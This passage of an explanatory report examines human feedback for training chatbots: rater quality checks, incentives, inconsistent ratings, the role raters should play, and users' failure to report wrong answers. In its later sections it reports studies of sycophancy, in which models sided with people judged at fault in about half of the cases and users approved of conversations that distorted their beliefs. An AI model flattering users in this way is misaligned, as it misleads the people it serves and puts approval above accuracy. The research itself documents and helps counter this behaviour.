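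Human reviewers can be unreliable too. Xu and Malkin cite research in which people did only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written text. If most raters were honest, even a fairly good reviewer would wrongly suspect many of them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and that a reviewer correctly suspects 70 of them but also suspects 15% of the other 900. The reviewer would then suspect 205 raters, of whom 135, about two thirds, did not use AI.

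According to the documents, reviewers also must not tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide. The rule makes sense as a way to catch cheats, but it leaves an honest contractor with no good way to answer the accusation. It may also add to the uncertainty that pushes raters toward safe choices. Reviewers need other methods for simple comparisons, because a click has no writing style to examine.

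### What the usual checks miss

Golden questions are test items with known answers, mixed in with ordinary work. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) used them to check crowd workers who were sorting app users' comments. Each worker had to pass a ten-item entry test, and after that one item in ten was a test. Of the 711 people who started, 555 passed the checks and contributed. About a third of the judgements collected came from the tests, so the checking took up a good deal of paid time.

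Researchers can write golden questions themselves or, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did, choose items on which earlier raters strongly agreed. Such items are usually easy. A rater who passes them has probably read the text, but might still miss one wrong date in a long answer.

Another method is to show a rater the same pair of answers twice and see whether they change their choice. This needs no correct answer, so it suits questions of taste. But attentive people also change their minds sometimes (the next section explains why), and a rater who always picks the longer answer will be consistent.

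A company can use time on task to identify raters who click before they could have read the answers, but not those who open a task and then do something else. Fast work isn't always careless either, since a specialist may need only a few seconds to spot a fatal mistake. If the company also penalises slow work, its time records will partly measure how well raters keep to the limit.

The last common check compares each rater's choices with those of other raters or an expert. Suppose that careful raters nearly always agree on a set of pairs. Someone who guesses on half of them will match the others about 75% of the time. A pharmacist who reads every pair will match them just as often if she chooses differently in a quarter of the pairs because she notices wrong doses that the others miss. If the company drops everyone with less than 80% agreement, it will lose both raters.

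The table shows what each check would probably find for different kinds of rater:

| Rater | Golden questions | Repeated pairs | Time on task | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Fails about half | Inconsistent about half the time | Often too fast | About half |
| Always picks the longer answer | Passes if longer answers are usually better | Consistent | Often too fast | Usually above half |
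| Copies a chatbot | Passes most | Mostly consistent | Can look normal | High |
| Picks the worse answer on purpose | Fails nearly all | Consistent | Looks normal | Very low |
| Reads carefully but often dissents | Passes if the answers are truly clear-cut | Mostly consistent | Looks normal | Low |

Using several checks together helps. For example, golden questions and repeated pairs can separate the pharmacist from the guesser. But the rater who copies a chatbot may do well on all four checks and could look like one of the best workers on the project.

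### What checking costs

An expert can check raters by reviewing a sample of each one's work, but the sample has to be large. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated how many items an ideal inspector would need to tell a careful rater from one who guesses on some of the items. On three of four preference datasets, the inspector needed roughly 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to a reasonable level. The fourth required far fewer because most of its pairs had a clearly better answer.

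Close calls cause the difficulty. If η is the share of items that a rater judges carefully, and the rest are coin flips, then:

chance of agreeing with the expert = (1 + c × η) / 2

Let c measure how often careful raters agree with the expert, from 0 if they agree no more often than chance to 1 if they always agree. If careful people, including experts, split 75 to 25 on every pair, two of them will agree only 62.5% of the time, so c is 0.25. A rater who guesses on a fifth of the items will agree with the expert 60% of the time, 2.5 points less than a careful rater. That gap equals two standard errors only with about 1,500 checked items.

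For repeated pairs, the same formula gives the chance that a rater's two choices match, and c is usually much higher because attentive people mostly agree with themselves. If a careful rater repeats her choice 95% of the time, an otherwise equally careful rater who guesses on a fifth of the items will repeat hers 86% of the time. About 60 repeated pairs are enough to show that difference. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend this method over expert checks for preference data, but their model assumes that careless raters choose at random, so it doesn't cover people who follow a lazy rule or copy a chatbot.

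If a rater compares 1,000 pairs a week at $1 each and an expert charges $10 to check a pair, checking 300 pairs would cost $3,000, three times as much as the ratings. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that budget could hire the experts to do the rating, though it would then need a way to check the experts.

Golden questions are cheaper because a company can reuse them. If three experts each charge $10 a question to agree on the answers to 100 questions, the set costs $3,000. If 1,000 raters answer the set, it costs $3 per rater, plus the raters' pay for answering. But raters can discuss the questions with each other, and they soon recognize a small set, so the company has to keep adding new ones.

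### Paying raters to be careful

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal, here the AI company, pays an agent, the rater, for work whose quality it can't observe directly. The company announces how it will pay, for example a fixed amount plus a bonus for passing a test. The rater then decides how much care to take, weighing the expected pay against the effort. The company never sees that effort, only the results on the test items.

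Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and a careful rater gives the expected answer to 95% of golden questions. The number of questions then makes a large difference to who gets the bonus:

| Share of items judged carefully | Passes with 2 golden questions | With 20 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 92% | 99% |
| 80% | 74% | 46% | 16% |
| Half | 53% | 6% | under 1% |
| None | 25% | under 1% | under 1% |

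Suppose a batch of ratings pays $150 and takes ten hours to do carefully. Guessing on a fifth of the items saves the rater two hours, worth $30 at that rate. With two golden questions, guessing lowers the rater's chance of a bonus by only 16 percentage points, so the bonus must be about $184 to make guessing unprofitable. A bonus of about $64 is enough with 20 questions, and about $36 is enough with 100.

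A rater can still gain by cutting corners slightly. With 100 golden questions and a $40 bonus, guessing on 5% of the items saves half an hour, worth $7.50, and lowers the expected bonus by about $3.90. A rater who cares only about money will therefore do slightly less than the company wants, staying just far enough above the pass mark to be fairly safe.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show how fast the gap between the company's outcome and the ideal case, in which it can see effort directly, shrinks as the number of test items, n, grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus, and to 1/n with pay that rises steadily with the test score. Going from 100 test items to 400 therefore cuts the gap to a bit less than half with the bonus, and to a quarter with steadily rising pay.

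The gap exists because people dislike uncertain pay. Even a careful rater sometimes misses the bonus through bad luck, so the company has to pay more to make that risk acceptable. In earlier theory, the gap closes exponentially fast if workers can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. It closes much more slowly here because raters can reduce their effort little by little.

These results describe what happens as the number of test items becomes large. A company with only 20 golden questions can't use them to choose a payment rule. A pass-or-fail bonus also has the advantage of setting a clear minimum standard.

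### Choosing good golden questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues argue that a good golden question needs a nearly certain answer. If careful people would split evenly on a pair, a "wrong" choice doesn't show whether the rater was paying attention. The question must also look like ordinary work, or raters will save their effort for the test items and rush through the rest.

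Test pairs need obvious answers, but such pairs may stand out because many real comparisons are close calls. The researchers suggest using a reward model to find the pairs where it is most confident, then having experts remove the unsuitable ones. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model's choices matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. But if the experts miss a pair that the model got confidently wrong, raters who answer it correctly will fail the test.

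The researchers tried this method with 90 raters on Prolific. Each rater chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 raters, the tests were ordinary-looking golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select.

The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers:

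| Type of test | Raters who passed both tests | Raters who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of test identified raters who did better on the rest of the work. The ordinary-looking questions seemed to separate better raters from worse ones more sharply, but with 45 people in each group, a four-point advantage could easily be due to chance. Two test items are also far fewer than the several dozen to 100 that the researchers recommend, and someone who guessed on everything would have passed both a quarter of the time.

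The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone had the chance to earn it. To find out, researchers could offer the bonus to half the raters, pay the other half the same average amount as a flat fee, and compare their accuracy on ordinary pairs. Including some pairs with subtle mistakes would help, since a bonus for passing easy tests might only encourage people to read closely enough to pass them.

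## What does a rating mean when the rater has no settled opinion?

A rater can know the subject, read both answers closely, and still have no real preference between them. She has to choose anyway, and may choose the other answer if asked again next week. Repeating questions can reveal these changes, but a changed choice can come from indifference, mixed feelings, a slip or an unclear question. Raters with firm opinions also disagree with each other, and whether that disagreement counts as error depends on what the developer wanted to learn.

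### Opinions formed when someone asks

Survey researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. Converse argued that many people had no meaningful opinion on an issue but answered anyway, more or less at random. A rater is in the same position when she has to choose between two chatbot replies to "Hello", such as "Hi! How can I help?" and "Hello! What can I do for you?", and probably doesn't care which is better.

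People can also form a preference while they are answering, so their answer depends on how they are asked. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence of this, including "preference reversals", in which people rank the same options differently when asked in two equivalent ways. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she has failed an exam. One answer comforts her and the other sets out a revision plan. A rater may favour the comforting answer after reading several cold ones, but the plan after reading several vague ones. The rater has a reason each time, but the developer can't assume that he would choose the same way tomorrow.

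A developer can't tell weak opinions from real disagreement using a single round of ratings. Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A. Perhaps 60% of raters always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B, or perhaps nobody minds much and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing A. The reward model learns the same difference in reward between A and B, 0.41, in both cases. If the developer asks the same raters again, all of them will repeat their choice in the first case, but only 52% will in the second (0.6² + 0.4²). The difference matters because training the model to give answer A would disappoint 40% of raters in the first case and hardly any in the second.

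### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, that developers should check whether ratings reflect stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. They looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets.

The first dataset, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each judged how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful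 as possible).

Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of ratings inconsistent if one person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. An appendix gives 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, based on almost 44,000 pairs. Those pairs may include different answers to the same prompt, which a rater often should score differently, so the 20% figure is probably safer.

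In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person had given very different scores to exactly the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
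| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | An answer that agreed with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The researchers inferred the cause without asking the raters what they had been thinking. They relied partly on whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about that kind of content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in the first row. The person who scored the greeting may have been sure that it was fine without knowing where a fine greeting belongs between "Terrible" and "Perfect", though they would have had no trouble choosing between it and an insult.

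Some of the repeated ratings may also have been made at the same time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two answers from the same model at each step, so a rater could have scored two identical answers on one screen. Several of the published examples pair a high score with exactly 50, which could mean that the slider started in the middle and the rater never moved it. The 44 cases are also extreme because the researchers kept only scores at least 15 points apart. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating on a scale adds some noise to each person's scores, because it takes more thought than choosing an answer.

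PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests that differed in wording. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent. Raters' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 5% of cases for harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but in 24% for requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored one reactor request 100 and the other 0.

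It is debatable whether the reactor requests are equivalent. One refers to ignoring alarms and the other to maximising power output, and raters scored the one about alarms 15 points higher on average. Many of them may have seen a real difference. If they were only reacting to the wording, the effect is an error they share.

In four other pairs, the researcher judged one request more harmful than the other. Raters scored the milder request more than 15 points higher in 8% of cases. These reversals are harder to explain as considered opinions, though Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some raters may have misread the scale.

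### Whose ratings would a filter remove?

In the paper's best-known result, filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Details in the appendix suggest the effect is smaller.

The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

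The reversals come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all the raters, panels from the consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half on 11. The published figure of 18.7% seems to add these together, for 28 prompts. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only 17 prompts, or 11.3%. Removing a random half would probably have changed some close verdicts too, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

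Even 11% would matter to a company deciding which requests its model should refuse. Whether the new verdicts are better depends on what the filter measures, and for this analysis the researchers used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected from the same number of the rater's scores picked at random

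A rater can get a high inconsistency value without scoring similar requests differently. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so one theme can include both mild and severe requests. Suppose two people rate five requests on one theme, in order of severity. The first scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the second scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 16 and 800. If the two people's scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second person's inconsistency value is 50 times higher, even though she distinguished the requests more carefully.

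Her average score is also much lower, at 50 compared with 97, so the measure may penalise people for being lenient towards mild requests. This could help explain why the raters with higher inconsistency gave lower harm ratings (a strong correlation of −0.65).

The filter probably wouldn't exclude any one demographic group. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency. The filter would mainly remove lenient raters, and a model trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests. We can't tell from the data whether that would be an improvement, because there is no independent standard of harm to compare the ratings with.

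### What consistency can show

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that inattention could explain the results. They say that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, though they give no figures. This is plausible, since careful people do change their minds, but the researchers attribute four of their 44 cases to confusion or inattention.

To the objection that developers can treat all these problems as noise and use better statistics, the researchers reply that different causes need different remedies. A developer should drop or discount ratings from people with no opinion, ask more specific questions when people are forming opinions on the spot, and rewrite a confusing task. The researchers also argue that the inconsistent raters' errors wouldn't cancel out, because those raters leaned towards leniency. The first argument is convincing, but the second relies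 on the measure that may confuse leniency with inconsistency.

Repeating 5% of the items in a project of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 bill, and some would object to that cost. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They agree with critics that nobody knows how common the problem is across real training data, or whether filtering on consistency produces a better reward model.

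They also accept that an inconsistent rater can have a real preference. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a developer can reasonably train on that. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a useful rating. If a company wants informative answers but a rater takes "helpful" to mean comforting, she may give the same wrong answer every time. A changed answer is therefore a good reason to examine the question more closely, but a weak reason to exclude the rater.

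### The item, the rater or the question

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether disagreement comes from the item, the rater or the form of the question. Thirty-three computer science graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They rated single answers for quality from 1 to 5, and at another time compared the two answers in a pair directly, with the option of saying that neither was better. The same two students judged each item in both forms. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

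| Agreement between two students | Single ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted κ for scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference, including "neither" | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |

Developers usually favour comparisons because they expect people to find them easier, but the students didn't clearly agree more when comparing. A student's preference in one form matched their preference in the other only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed on a comparison. Most of the mismatches involved "neither", and only 12% of the preferences were complete reversals.

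Raters also disagreed strongly about different items in the two forms. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while chance would give about 0.11. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

Their experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because no student answered the same question in the same form twice. If students would have matched their own earlier choices only 60% of the time even with the form unchanged, then changing the form made no difference. To test the effect of the rater, the study mainly compared people with small language models of at most 8 billion parameters. The models disagreed about different items than the students did, but this doesn't show how much ratings depend on which people a company hires.

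A "no preference" option is a simple way to avoid collecting meaningless choices. The students used it in 20% of comparisons. If they had been forced to choose and had guessed, 10% of all choices would have been wrong at random. A developer would then have needed about 56% more data to detect a close preference, according to the formula given earlier.

### Whose judgement does the developer want?

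Even people with settled opinions will disagree. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers can't tell whether this disagreement is a problem until they decide what role ratings should play. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can represent the public, with authority of their own to decide how a model should behave.

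Suppose a user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election. One answer says that Joe Biden won, and the other declines to take a position. If 70% of raters choose the first answer, the meaning of the other 30% depends on the role:

| Role of the ratings | Who should rate | How to treat the 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who know the company's policy | As errors, if the policy is to answer |
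| Evidence about the fact | People who know how the result was established | As errors, if they think the first answer is false |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample of the public | As part of the result, which the company should keep |
| Authority | A random or representative sample whose decision binds the company | As a legitimate minority that lost the vote |

Coyne would give raters authority here, because a chatbot's refusal to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy even though the election has a factual result. But the public can only decide whether a chatbot should discuss the election, since no vote by raters can change who won. Coyne generally advises splitting a judgement into parts and collecting each one separately. In this case, specialists could check the claim while a representative panel decided whether the model should make it. The company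 would still have to decide how much each part counts, which Coyne leaves open.

Few paid raters have this kind of authority. They would have to represent the public, and the company would have to agree in advance to follow their decision. Even PRISM, which recruited unusually widely, had a disproportionately white, Western and educated sample. In simulations with PRISM's US sample, Kirk and colleagues found that models chosen by men alone tended to suit everyone else less well. Even the most popular model would be a person's first choice out of four only 45% of the time, so much of the disagreement would probably remain even if every rater were careful and consistent.

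Companies have often mixed these roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them. But part of their instructions told raters only to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this doesn't make clear whose standard to apply. When Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, it mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Its researchers disagreed with the raters on about 37% of comparisons, but some of that disagreement was to be expected given the instructions and shouldn't count as error.

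The role also determines whether a developer should filter out inconsistent raters. If ratings are meant to extend the company's judgement, it can drop anyone who applies its policy unreliably. If they are evidence about facts, it should first check that the consistent raters are right more often. If they measure public opinion, dropping the lenient half would bias the result, just as discarding undecided voters who lean towards one party would bias a poll. If the raters have authority, filtering takes votes away from people who may not have made up their minds before they were asked.

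## Do people correct a model when it is wrong?

Most users who get a wrong answer never report it. Some don't notice the error, others notice but see no point in reporting it, and others like the answer anyway. As a result, a wrong answer can get more approvals than complaints.

### How a wrong answer can earn 71% approval

Suppose 1,000 users get the same wrong answer. Of these, 200 notice the error, and 5% of them press thumbs-down. The other 800 don't notice, and 3% of them press thumbs-up. The company then records 10 complaints and 24 approvals, a 71% approval rate, and hears nothing from the other 966 users.

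Users who noticed the error were more likely to press a button than those who didn't, but they were too few to outweigh the rest. As with other shared errors, collecting more ratings wouldn't help.

Comparing answers helps somewhat. If 3% of satisfied users press thumbs-up, a correct answer shown to 1,000 users would get 30 approvals and no complaints, so it would still score higher than the wrong one. But if 800 of the 1,000 users noticed that an answer was wrong, it would get 40 complaints and 6 approvals, so only 13% of its ratings would be positive. The penalty for an error therefore depends mainly on how easy it is to spot, however much harm it does.

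### Errors that users don't notice

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. Language models searched each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use. In three of these, the user checks Claude's work by verifying facts, pointing out missing context, or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

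Users checked less when Claude produced something that looked finished. About 12% of the conversations involved a document, an app, a piece of code or a similar product. In these, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check a fact and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning, although they were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal.

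In 86% of the conversations, users built on an earlier answer instead of accepting it and moving on. Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in these conversations as in the others. Questioning an answer also continues the conversation, so the difference doesn't show that longer conversations make people more critical.

Anthropic could see only what people typed. A programmer who ran the code and found a bug would count as not having checked it unless she mentioned it to Claude. The sample also left out conversations with a single exchange, in which people may have accepted the first answer.

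In experiments, researchers know which answers are wrong, so they can measure how often people accept them. The five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave people access to AI advice that was usually wrong. These people almost stopped answering "I don't know". When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, and they felt more confident. Some must therefore have given up correct answers they already knew or could have worked out.

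*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. Participants gave an answer, received the assistant's advice and could then change their minds. When they never found out the correct answers, they didn't significantly adjust to how reliable the assistant was. By the final questions, assistants were changing people's minds 89% of the time when people had been unsure at first, and 44% of the time when people had been confident.

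Learning the correct answers helped, but a consistently unhelpful assistant still persuaded unsure participants 61% of the time. Its success rate fell to 21%, not significantly better than chance, only among participants who had been very confident.

These experiments used unusually bad assistants. It makes sense to trust a source that is nearly always right, so the percentages don't measure how often people miss errors in everyday use. But many users are like the unsure participants. They ask because they don't know, and often nobody tells them later whether the answer was right.

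There is some evidence that people can sense when a model is wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants talked to a model about questions with two possible answers, and they moved less towards the model's guess when that guess was wrong. But there was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone.

People can also reject good answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which some users hesitated to accept a model's predictions even when the model was far more accurate than people. It also reviews an experiment in which people with access to AI checked facts less and did worse on medical questions. A company that treats every complaint as a correction will therefore collect some mistaken corrections and miss many errors that users don't report.

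### Errors that users notice but don't report

People seldom rate a model's answers, even when doing so takes only about a second and the press of a button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 answers.

Older public chatbots got more ratings. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes the first users of a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports on a much larger set of that chatbot's conversations. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) covers the 2017 Alexa Prize, a competition in which owners of Amazon's speakers talked to chatbots and could rate the conversation as a whole.

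| Product | Answers rated | Conversations rated |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa Prize chatbots, 2017 | One score per conversation | Under 50% |
| BlenderBot 3, largest version, 2022 | 7.0% | Not reported |
| BlenderBot 3, larger dataset, 2023 | 4.8% | 19% |
| Google's coding assistant, 2025 | 0.6% | 2% |

These products are too different to show a trend. People visited BlenderBot's website to try out a chatbot, while Google's developers had work to finish. Rates for today's large consumer chatbots could differ from all of these.

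Google's developers expressed dissatisfaction much more often in their messages than through ratings. A language model classified about 7% of their messages, or roughly 2,500, as negative in tone. Even if all 200 ratings had been thumbs-down on answers that provoked such a message, at least 92% of the negative messages would have had no accompanying rating. The classifier made some mistakes, but far too few to explain the difference. The 5% in the invented example is therefore not unrealistically low.

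The BlenderBot data suggest something similar. Crowd workers looked at a sample of replies that users hadn't rated and judged 17.5% of them bad. So for every 100 replies, users pressed thumbs-down on about two and left about 17 other bad ones unrated. The most common complaints were that replies were nonsensical or off topic, which most people would notice, so users probably saw many of the unrated bad replies and didn't bother to report them.

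Only 31% of BlenderBot's users in the larger dataset ever gave a rating. Their dislikes seemed slightly more reliable than their likes. In the 2022 study, crowd workers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes.

People don't always tell a model about the errors they see. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people who regularly used chatbots for complex tasks and five who didn't. The experienced users often repeated or reworded a request instead of explaining what was wrong. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another model or finished the work themselves. Some found it hard to put the problem into words. Most of the inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

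These responses make sense for the user. A developer who says the code still crashes may get working code a minute later, but pressing thumbs-down doesn't fix anything for her. It can only help later users, and she has no way of knowing whether it will.

The design of feedback buttons can add to the problem. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no feedback mechanism. Others hid the buttons until the user hovered over an answer or pressed and held it, and some offered them on the website but not in the mobile version.

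The researchers, some of whom worked at eBay, also tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. Some users doubted that anyone would read their comments or fix the problem. When they imagined a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support, partly because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. A company that counts only thumbs-down clicks could therefore miss some of the worst errors.

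### Wrong answers that people like

A user may also approve of an answer because it agrees with her. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite work from 2023 showing that human feedback can encourage models to favor agreement over accuracy. More recent experiments measure how much people prefer agreement and how it affects them.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other Reddit users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

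The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of agreement in points on a seven-point scale.

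| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

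Giving the reply a warm, humanlike style instead of a neutral one did not significantly affect people's judgements of the conflict, and neither did telling them that it came from an AI system instead of a person. People rated the reply lower in quality and trusted it less when they were told that AI wrote it, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written would therefore probably not protect them.

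The imagined conflicts give better evidence than the real ones that people prefer *wrong* answers, because outsiders had judged who was at fault. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, according to a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues that reports two of the three experiments. Some of the participants who described real conflicts may have been in the right.

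The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition to compare with support and criticism, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as agreement. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in ratings comes from people enjoying agreement and how much from disliking criticism.

An increase of half a point to a point is modest, and many people must have rated a critical answer highly. But the preference appeared in all three experiments, so when the agreeable answer is wrong, preferring it is an error that raters share.

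Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a related pattern in more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, moral judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on the type of harm.

Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief had above-average approval. These users usually didn't know the belief was false, so they had no reason to complain. But approval was well below average when users had acted on the model's advice or moral judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Many of these users had expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted.

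Each of these ratings applied to a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a different answer. Anthropic's reward model, which it calls a preference model, also didn't clearly favor what the users favored. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, the share of answers with these risks didn't change much.

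Users' preference for agreement can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Suppose a correct answer tells 1,000 users that they were at fault in an argument. If 300 of them resent it and 5% of those press thumbs-down, the answer gets 15 negative ratings. If 3% of the other 700 press thumbs-up, it gets 21 positive ratings. That makes 58% of its ratings positive, compared with 71% for the wrong answer in the earlier example.

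### When a rater has to answer

Paid raters can't stay silent in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of them compare a wrong answer with a correct one, and again 200 notice the error. If those 200 choose the correct answer and the other 800 split evenly, the correct answer gets 60% of the votes. Forcing everyone to choose adds a lot of noise, but the votes still reflect the error that the 200 noticed.

That advantage disappears if raters are afraid to disagree. As an earlier section described, some companies check raters against each other or a reviewer, and raters who score low can lose work. If half of the 200 pick the wrong answer because they expect a reviewer to prefer it, the correct answer gets only 500 votes out of 1,000. Penalties for skipping instead make people guess when they would rather admit that they can't judge.

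Raters may be as susceptible to flattery as users are, even though the answers aren't about them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who only imagined a conflict preferred agreement at least as strongly as people who discussed their own. But the researchers told those who imagined it to take the user's point of view, and raters told to judge accuracy might do better.

### Which changes would help?

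The invented example shows why a simple drive for more ratings may achieve little. Each row changes one thing about the original 1,000 users:

| Change | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| Everyone is twice as likely to press a button | 48 | 20 | 71% |
| Everyone has to press one | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Only those who notice are twice as likely to press | 24 | 20 | 55% |
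| Twice as many people notice | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Making everyone vote raises approval of a wrong answer because it adds votes from people who missed the error. A company gets more from helping people notice errors, or making it easier for those who do to explain what is wrong.

### Helping people notice errors

Adding an explanation to an answer may not help people notice when it is wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Showing sources can help people reject wrong answers, and people can rely less on a model when it expresses uncertainty in the first person. Questions that prompt people to reason about an answer can also help them recognise flawed claims.

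People tend to dislike designs that make them think harder, even when those designs reduce their reliance on wrong advice. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction may therefore drop the one that produces better corrections.

Another option is to present the case for both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, participants who saw AI-written arguments for each of the two possible answers were more accurate than other participants when the model's own guess was wrong. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it should be confirmed in another experiment before anyone relies on it.

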